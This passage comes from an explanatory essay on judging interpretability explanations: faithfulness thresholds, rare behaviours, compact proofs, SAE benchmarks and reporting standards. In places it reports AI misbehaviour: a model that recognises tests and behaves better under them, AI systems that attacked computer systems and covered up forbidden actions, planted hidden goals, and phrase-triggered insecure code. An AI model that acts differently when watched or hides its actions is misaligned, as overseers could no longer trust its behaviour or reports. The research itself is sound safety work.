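One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible, because being certain of any answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it changes the answer, and that requires knowing the whole model. The commenter had once hoped for good informal arguments instead, but thinks that backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even those hard in practice.

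### A behaviour on one input in 10,000

The case for explaining nearly everything is strongest for rare behaviours. Suppose a prompt contains a certain phrase on 1 input in 10,000, and the model then gives an insecure code continuation a probability of 99%. An explanation that matches the model on all other inputs but misses this behaviour gives that continuation a probability of 0.1%. If the test text contains the insecure continuation, the explanation's loss on those inputs is ln(0.99 / 0.001) = 6.9 nats higher than the model's. Averaged over all inputs, its loss is only 0.00069 nats higher.

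If an explanation is allowed to add up to 0.01 nats to the average loss, it could lack 14 behaviours like this one and still pass. If the same 0.01 nats were spread evenly over all inputs, it would lower a probability of 90% to 89.1%, which hardly matters to someone explaining a common task. A limit on average error doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

In general, if a behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs and losing it costs d nats each time, then

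average error of an explanation without the behaviour ≥ p · d

This holds for KL divergence but not for loss, where improvements on other inputs can hide the damage. An average KL below p · d therefore rules out that the explanation has lost the behaviour completely. In the example, d is about 6.8 nats when measured by KL:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Average KL must be below |
|---|---|
| every input | 6.8 nats |
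| 1 input in 100 | 0.068 nats |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 0.00068 nats |
| 1 input in a million | 0.0000068 nats |

Current dictionaries are far from meeting the limits in the lower rows. Of the Gemma-7B SAEs compared earlier, the least damaging one exceeded the limit for 1 input in 10,000 by a factor of about eight, and it replaced only a single attention layer's output.

Bushnaq (2024) similarly argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might still raise the loss by just a fraction of a nat.

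The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) discusses a recent result of this kind from the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats, that is an increase of 0.058 nats, which could come from losing more than 80 behaviours like the one above. According to the post, interpretability was supposed to help explain unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour.

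Researchers who already suspect a behaviour don't need such a small average error, because they can test the explanation on prompts that contain the phrase, where its error is an obvious 6.9 nats. Behaviours that nobody suspects are harder to catch, because a random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no example. Searching for the worst inputs improves the chance of finding one, but covers only the inputs tried.

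### Grading an explanation by what it proves

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) replace the faithfulness score with a proven guarantee of model performance. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models answer correctly on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one.

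A proof here is a calculation on the model's weights that ends in a guarantee, such as "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs". A good proof is tight (the guarantee is close to the true accuracy) and short (it takes few arithmetic operations). Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. Someone who knows how the model works can check many inputs at once. For example, small numbers get little attention when the input contains a much larger one, so one worst-case check can cover all of them.

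| Proof | Knowledge of the model it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The sub-cubic proof is tens of millions of times shorter than brute force, but the accuracy it guarantees is almost 30 points lower. The proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. Ordinary ablation is a much easier test to pass. Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position, which their explanation treats as irrelevant, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

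They also found that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee is tighter for models in which that direction is more dominant. For the type with the clearest trend, the direction's dominance accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness.

But the guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof, so a loose guarantee can come from a poor proof as well as a poor explanation. Without one algebraic trick, the guarantee falls from 70% to 35%, although the proof is about as long. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. The first part is 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1. The second part is within 1 of 10 when y is 0, and within 1 of 0 when y is 1. The sum is never below 9. A proof that takes the minimum of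 each part separately guarantees only 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 1 for the second. The trick is to move the second part's average for each y into the first part, which then always equals 10. What remains of the second part is never below −1, so the guarantee rises to 9.

Small errors make this worse when they pass through several steps. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and simplifying the product as a whole causes little error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. This is a serious obstacle for large models, which have many layers. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, but that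 would no longer guarantee anything about unusual combinations of errors.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations, notes that compact proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. Their accuracy guarantees also have a plain meaning, unlike a faithfulness score of 0.8. But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The guarantee covers the worst case for the unexplained parts of the model, but it is an average over inputs, so it can't rule out failure on 1 input in 10,000. Ruling that out would take a guarantee above 99.99%, which is higher than these models' actual accuracy.

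### The case for judging explanations by their uses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and wish they had measured progress differently. They considered zero error unrealistic and couldn't tell what a lower but non-zero error would let them do. They now recommend proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a real goal such as detecting deception.

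One such task had already changed the team's view of SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained classifiers called probes on some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and tested the probes on others. The test also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters.

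A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could match SAEs, including at spotting flaws in datasets. In a post about that work, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

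Nanda and colleagues' main example of success did not require a complete explanation. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

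The accuracy of the interpretation still matters here. Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check.

Anthropic's interpretability team later made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models can also complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer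 problems by reading it. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

These are good reasons to work on partial explanations now, but they don't show that partial explanations are accurate enough. Lindsey's team says its text-based tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

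### Whether better reconstruction helps with other tests

The choice between the two standards would matter less if lower reconstruction error reliably made SAEs more useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. Only one of its eight tests measures reconstruction. The others include tests of how well single features match known concepts, whether editing one fact leaves others unchanged, and whether removing a few features removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession.

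The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality, ranks fifth of seven on loss recovered when fewer than 100 features are active. Yet it does best on five of the eight tests in the usual range of L0 (the number of active features). Enlarging the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 features improves loss recovered and the scores for written descriptions of features. But it worsens absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some of its examples because a more specific feature responds to them instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might fail to respond to 5% of them for no obvious reason.

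Reconstruction still matters, though. The oldest design, plain ReLU, has the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beats it on absorption and three further tests. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient. Their results suggest that a dictionary with much worse reconstruction may be worse in other ways too, but that a small improvement in reconstruction is little evidence of a better dictionary.

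The other tests have weaknesses too. Matryoshka's advantage at removing unwanted associations didn't appear in a smaller model. In an audit, Chanin found that most of the benchmark's metrics couldn't reliably distinguish variants of one design, and Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions achieved most of the trained SAE's gain on probing. Researchers who replace a reconstruction threshold with a task score therefore still have to choose a baseline and a threshold for the task.

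### Faithful enough for a particular use

Jacovi and Goldberg would reject a single cut-off for all purposes. They observed that researchers kept testing whether explanation methods were strictly faithful and kept finding counterexamples. They consider this unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must fail on some inputs. That claim is realistic for language models, but it does not hold for every circuit, since a circuit that leaves out only parts of the model that do nothing loses no information. Jacovi and Goldberg want criteria for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, and suggest grading faithfulness separately for each model and task, or for each region of inputs.

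The p · d rule shows how the purpose of an explanation can determine the cut-off. Someone explaining how GPT-2 usually picks the right name can accept an error of 0.01 nats or more. Someone debugging a single strange answer needs the explanation to be accurate on that prompt and a few variations, while the average error on other text hardly matters. Someone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden behaviour as rare as 1 input in 10,000 needs an average error below about 0.0007 nats, or a different kind of evidence.

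This makes one of Smith and colleagues' suggestions doubtful. They say that "a decent approximation" of the model's computation may be enough for several important goals, including detecting deceptive models. It may well be enough for debugging failures that people have already seen. But if a model deceives only in rare circumstances, an approximation can be decent on average and still leave out the computation behind the deception.

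Jacovi and Goldberg also disagree with judging faithfulness by usefulness. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind a model's answer, but highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

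The example is a good objection to measuring faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation's help. It is a weaker objection to the tasks that Nanda and colleagues prefer for testing understanding, such as predicting the effect of a change inside the model, because random highlights would fail those. But success at a practical task justifies using a tool only for that task. The linear probe, for example, detects harmful requests very well but explains almost nothing about how the model handles them.

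### What would settle the disagreement

The main factual dispute is about what the unexplained part contains. Nanda and colleagues think models have some clear structure that determines most of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to ignore the tail or limit its effects, but they note that larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller SAEs left as error.

Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on an SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. The error term therefore contained information about harmful intent, which safety researchers would least want to lose. This supports Gao's worry about incomplete explanations. It also supports the pragmatic view, because the researchers could detect the information with a probe that took little compute, without explaining the rest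 of the model. The probe worked because they knew what to look for and had thousands of labelled examples.

Hidden behaviours that nobody has labelled would therefore be a better test. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it. One could extend this by planting behaviours that occur on 1 input in 100, 1,000 or 10,000, then giving some investigators explanations with different amounts of error and others only simple tools, such as probes and prompting. The investigators should not see the training data, because some training documents in the original experiment were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search.

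If investigators found the rare behaviours as often with rough explanations or simple tools as with very accurate explanations, there would be little reason to demand near-complete recovery for this purpose. Near-complete recovery would be the right standard for finding rare behaviours if success depended on an average error near or below p · d, even if explaining common behaviours doesn't require it.

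## What a study should report

The right cut-off depends on what an explanation is for, so no single cut-off suits every reader. Researchers can publish enough detail for readers to apply their own and see which other choices affect the verdict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen without that detail. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results incomparable.

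### Describing the test

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablations precisely and to say which task they expect the circuit to perform. Otherwise two studies can report "faithfulness" for quite different tests. A full description covers all six of the choices into which they divide an ablation:

- the units of the graph, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace components, connections or whole paths
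- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a run on an altered prompt
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Some of these choices follow from what a study claims. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by replacing connections, and those who specify token positions should test it at those positions. Miller and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

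Sheng and Fu end their study of proof-writing models with recommendations for anyone who extracts circuits. Most of these would have prevented a misreading of their own results.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Which circuit the study reports | the same models can have the largest or the smallest circuits |
| Extraction rule and threshold | another loss budget can reverse a size comparison |
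| Scoring and tie-breaking rules | list order can make two models seem to share heads |
| Random baseline | chance overlap can look like a shared mechanism |
| Whether a head's query and key inputs are one node or two | the possible nodes and edges differ between studies |
| Level of comparison: heads, groups of connections or single weights | readers can mistake overlap at one level for overlap at another |
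| Boundary tests and negative controls | readers can't tell where the claim stops holding |

Overlap scores need a random baseline even when they are high. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model, the top ten groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77 at the sparsity they studied most closely.

Lan and colleagues want such lists to stay short and open to revision. They cite as a precedent a minimal reporting standard in biology that lets scientists interpret and compare microarray experiments, which measure gene activity.

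### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Describing a test completely doesn't establish that its score supports the study's claim. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would support the claim. For a circuit found by replacing activations, they list three: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the replacement doesn't activate a dormant pathway elsewhere, and the measure captures the behaviour in question.

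Their protocol has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu audited published papers to see whether researchers already do this. They also counted papers that cite a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions.

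| Papers | Coders | Material | Section on assumptions | Score offered as causal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one | abstract and main text | none | 5, and 3 more in part |
| 30 | two | title, abstract and publication details | none | 19 or 26, depending on how they settle disagreements |
| 20 of those 30 | one of the authors | abstract | none | 16 |

The two larger audits can't show that the papers lack a section on assumptions, because the coders didn't read the main text, where such a section would be. Only the 10-paper audit provides evidence on this, and Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately instead of sampling them. In the 30-paper audit, the coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The audits show that some prominent papers lack a section on assumptions,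 but not how common this is. Lin and Liu say much the same about prevalence, and their argument for disclosure doesn't depend on it.

Their main example is the IOI circuit. The protocol would have required Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, to state and test the assumption that it includes every relevant pathway. Wang and colleagues did test something close to this with their completeness check, and reported that a deliberate search found cases where the circuit failed. The protocol would also have required them to say how that failure changes their claim.

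### Fixing the bar before the analysis

Researchers who commit to a threshold before seeing their results can't look at a score of 0.78 and then decide that 0.75 is good enough. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four such thresholds for an explanation of a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets.

| Comparison | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, by KL divergence | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
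| Weights, by mean squared difference | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured losses after ablating a component | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The outputs did not meet their threshold, and McCann reported a near-miss instead of relaxing the threshold. The three checks that passed mean little, as McCann acknowledges. The explanation uses the trained model's own weights, so the weights match automatically. The predicted effects are computed with integrated gradients, so they must equal the measured effects, apart from a small numerical error.

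McCann originally planned to predict the effects with a simpler gradient estimate. Its correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five models, so the explanation would have failed the threshold every time. Replacing the estimate was reasonable, because such estimates are unreliable near the end of training, but the new calculation made it impossible for the explanation to fail. Researchers therefore need to choose the calculation in advance, as well as the threshold.

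The thresholds were more informative when McCann used the explanation of one model to predict component effects in four others with different starting weights. Three of the four met the threshold for outputs, but the correlations for component effects were only 0.52 to 0.69. Without the other thresholds, readers might have taken the matching outputs as evidence that the models shared a mechanism.

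Two other studies show what else researchers can fix in advance. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), on the geometry of SAE features, fixed its hypotheses, decision rule and the smallest difference that would count, then found the opposite of what it had predicted. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) publishes a ledger of every prediction, including those that failed and those the experiments could not score, so readers can see that the successes weren't picked from a longer list.

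### Publishing the whole curve

A result reported at only one faithfulness threshold may not help readers who need a different one. If researchers publish faithfulness scores at many circuit sizes, readers can find the smallest circuit that meets any threshold they choose and check whether two curves cross. The areas under the curve that Mueller and colleagues calculate can't replace these individual scores.

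The circuit sizes tested should be close together where the faithfulness curve crosses common thresholds. For Elimadi's standard model, also testing circuits of 600, 700, 800 and 900 edges would cut the uncertainty in the size at which faithfulness reaches 80% from almost 500 edges to at most 100, without a new search.

Researchers also need to say what they count when they report a circuit's size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a weighted edge count that accounts for how many of a component's neurons are in the circuit, which helps when comparing circuits made of different units. A circuit assembled by hand has no ranking of parts to cut at different sizes, but researchers can report how its score falls as they remove parts in a stated order.

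### Repeating the analysis over many settings

A curve varies the size and leaves the other settings alone. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis for psychology, in which researchers repeat an analysis for every reasonable way of processing the data. For a circuit, this takes four steps:

1. List the settings and the defensible options for each.
2. Write a fixed rule that turns each result into a verdict.
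3. Run every combination.
4. Report the share of combinations that give the most common verdict, and how this changes when one setting stays fixed.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for IOI in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published code. The 15,840 combinations varied the search objective, the ablation, the altered prompts, the measure, the threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed that selects prompts. A program classified each circuit by whether early, middle or late layers dominate, and as sparse, moderate or distributed.

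The most common verdict, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations that produced a circuit. "Late layers, sparse" came second with 28.5%. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different verdicts 73.2% of the time. Fixing the measure, the most influential setting, lowered this only to 59.4%, and fixing the seed hardly changed it. Standardizing one setting would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

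Mahale overstates the conflict in saying that the two most common verdicts contradict each other, because they describe circuits of very different sizes. A 10-edge circuit near the output can be part of a 10,000-edge circuit that involves the whole model. Among circuits of equal size, the verdicts differed 27.5% of the time, which is a real but much smaller problem.

The 41.1% also needs careful interpretation because it comes mostly from large circuits. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges account for 2,692 of the 3,107 combinations behind the most common verdict. All circuits of those sizes gave a single verdict, as did random circuits of the same sizes, so a verdict can hold across many settings because the test could hardly have given another one. The 41.1% also excludes 8,279 combinations that found no circuit meeting their threshold. Counting them as disagreeing would lower the share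 to 19.6%. Mahale reports both problems and recommends publishing the number of discarded combinations and a breakdown by circuit size.

A study should also justify its choice of settings. *IPMAN* (2026) cites a political science analysis with 3.6 billion combinations, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses that fit causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend. When it applied this rule to three well-known social science cases, one finding of fragility held, one turned out to come from analyses that the assumptions ruled out, and one was reversed.

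A circuit study should leave out settings with known defects, such as averaging per-prompt percentages when some denominators are close to zero. Zero ablation and template-mean ablation can give the circuit different information, so researchers should report their results separately instead of pooling them into one percentage.

### Intervals and raw values

Even with every setting fixed, the score varies with the sample of prompts. Researchers can estimate this variation with a bootstrap. If they have 200 test prompts, they draw 200 at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from the saved values for those prompts. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as an interval. This requires no further model runs.

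To see how much the circuit varies, researchers have to repeat the search on resampled prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend using at least 100 resamples and reporting both the average overlap between the circuits and the variation in their error. They also suggest varying the strength of the intervention, which can change how consistent the circuits are. When they added noise to GPT-2 small's token vectors to create altered inputs, the overlap between circuits was most variable at a noise level of about 0.2.

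A study that makes a claim about a training method also needs several models trained with each method. If it trains only one model with each of two methods, testing the models on thousands of prompts can show precisely how the two differ, but not whether the methods caused the difference.

Intervals for a normalised score depend on its baseline, so studies should also publish the values used to calculate the score. For a dictionary, these are the model's original loss, its loss with the reconstructed activations, and its losses when the activations are replaced with zeros and with their mean. Readers can then calculate the loss recovered against either baseline. For a circuit, they are the logit differences of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model. Publishing these for each prompt also lets readers choose how to average them. KL divergence can't be calculated from any of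 these values, so researchers have to record it during the test.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers claim that "this 1,000-edge circuit explains the task", where the task is IOI in GPT-2 small. A short report might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Circuit | top 1,000 of 32,491 edges |
| Search | EAP-IG, effects summed over 200 prompts, ties broken at random |
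| Replacement | all other edges, at every token, take their mean over 100 prompts with three unrelated names |
| Test prompts | 200 new sentences from the 15 original templates, half in each name order |
| Measure | logit difference, averaged over prompts before taking the ratio |
| Raw values | full model 4.00, circuit 3.55, everything ablated 0.25 |
| Score | (3.55 − 0.25) / (4.00 − 0.25) = 0.88, interval 0.85–0.91 |
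| Bars, fixed in advance | score of 0.80; same name as the model on 90% of prompts |
| Curve | 0.42 at 250 edges, 0.70 at 500, 0.88 at 1,000, 0.93 at 2,000, 0.96 at 4,000 |
| Random baseline | best of 100 random 1,000-edge circuits scores 0.04 |
| Single prompts | same name as the model on 97%; 95th percentile of KL is 1.1 nats |
| Repeated searches | 100 resamples; average overlap 0.60, scores 0.83–0.90 |
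| Assumptions not tested | replacement values don't mislead the circuit; the circuit uses the model's own steps |

The claim looks good so far. The researchers then test the same circuit in 12 settings, combining three kinds of replacement value, two sets of templates and both measures.

| Replacement | Templates | Score | Interval | Same name as model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | original | 0.88 | 0.85–0.91 | 97% |
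| Mean | new | 0.84 | 0.81–0.87 | 94% |
| Single prompts | original | 0.83 | 0.79–0.87 | 93% |
| Single prompts | new | 0.71 | 0.66–0.76 | 86% |
| Zeros | original | 0.46 | 0.41–0.51 | 71% |
| Zeros | new | 0.38 | 0.33–0.43 | 66% |

The circuit passes in 6 of the 12 settings, but that share depends on which settings the researchers chose. If they had included a second kind of mean with the same results, it would have been 10 of 16. The pattern is more useful than the share. The circuit passes with means, passes narrowly with single prompts on the original templates, and fails in every setting with zeros.

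The repeated searches also weaken the word "this". With an average overlap of 0.60, two circuits share about 750 of their 1,000 edges, although all of them score above 0.80. The claim that survives is longer:

> In GPT-2 small, about 1,000 edges are enough to keep at least 80% of the average preference for the right name, on both the original templates and one new set, when the other edges are set to their mean over three-name prompts. If the other edges take values from single prompts instead, the result is borderline on the original templates and fails on the new ones. If they are set to zero, it fails on both. About a quarter of the edges change when the search uses another sample of prompts.

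The revised wording replaces "explains" with "are enough to keep" because none of these tests compares the circuit's steps with the model's. The circuit's size also depends on the 80% threshold, since a 90% threshold would require the 2,000-edge circuit.

### Objections

**A bar fixed in advance is still arbitrary.** Fixing a bar stops researchers from moving it, but doesn't make it the right one. It is best to base the bar on a use, as the p · d rule does for rare behaviours, or on a known failure. McCann damaged a copy of the bracket model so that it confused neighbouring nesting depths. The copy's KL divergence was 0.226, about 1,000 times that of the undamaged model, so a wide range of bars would have caught this error. Subtler errors would fall closer to the bar. Without a use or a realistic failure to base it on, the bar is still arbitrary, and researchers should report the score without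 a pass or fail.

**If a field adopts a common standard, people may optimise for it.** In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) studied two scores for explanations that highlight words in a text. The scores measure how a prediction changes when one deletes the highlighted words or keeps only those words. Texts with missing words look unusual, and the researchers used this to raise both scores dramatically without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. Circuit tests may be open to a similar trick, since ablation also puts models into unusual states. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) adds that a score can be valid for existing methods but stop being valid once people design new methods to maximise it.

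Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This guards against tuning a method to known prompts, but a method that exploits the measure itself, by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, will get a high CPR on the private prompts too. Requiring disclosure instead of a target score gives people less to optimise. But Lin and Liu concede that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

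**Full sweeps take too much compute on large models.** Mahale's grid required 1,320 circuit searches on a small model from 2019. Measuring every edge exactly takes about two model runs per edge and prompt, or 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small with 100 prompts. But many settings affect only the test, so researchers can reuse a saved circuit, as in the worked example. They can also sample combinations at random. With 100 samples, the estimated share is usually within 10 percentage points of the true share, even if the grid has billions of combinations.

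Even 100 searches may be impractical for the largest models, and Lan and colleagues leave this problem open. Results from small models may not carry over, because Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in Llama models with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small. The only adequate response is to limit the claim to the settings that the researchers tested.

Disclosure doesn't establish which setting is right. Mahale considers this an advantage, since a regulator could apply the procedure without deciding which choice is correct. The procedure is practical, but counting the settings in which a verdict holds doesn't show whether the verdict is right, because most of the settings may share a flaw, or only one may match the claim.

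Researchers can settle some choices, such as whether to replace components or connections, by following Miller and colleagues' advice to match the test to the claim. They could settle others by testing the assumptions that Lin and Liu want them to list. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* says that resolving the remaining disagreements takes evidence from outside the analysis. For circuits, that evidence could come from models with known mechanisms, but even in those models the correct circuit can depend on how one defines the task, as with X-Proportion. Researchers have to choose that definition themselves, because a reporting standard can't determine which task they mean.
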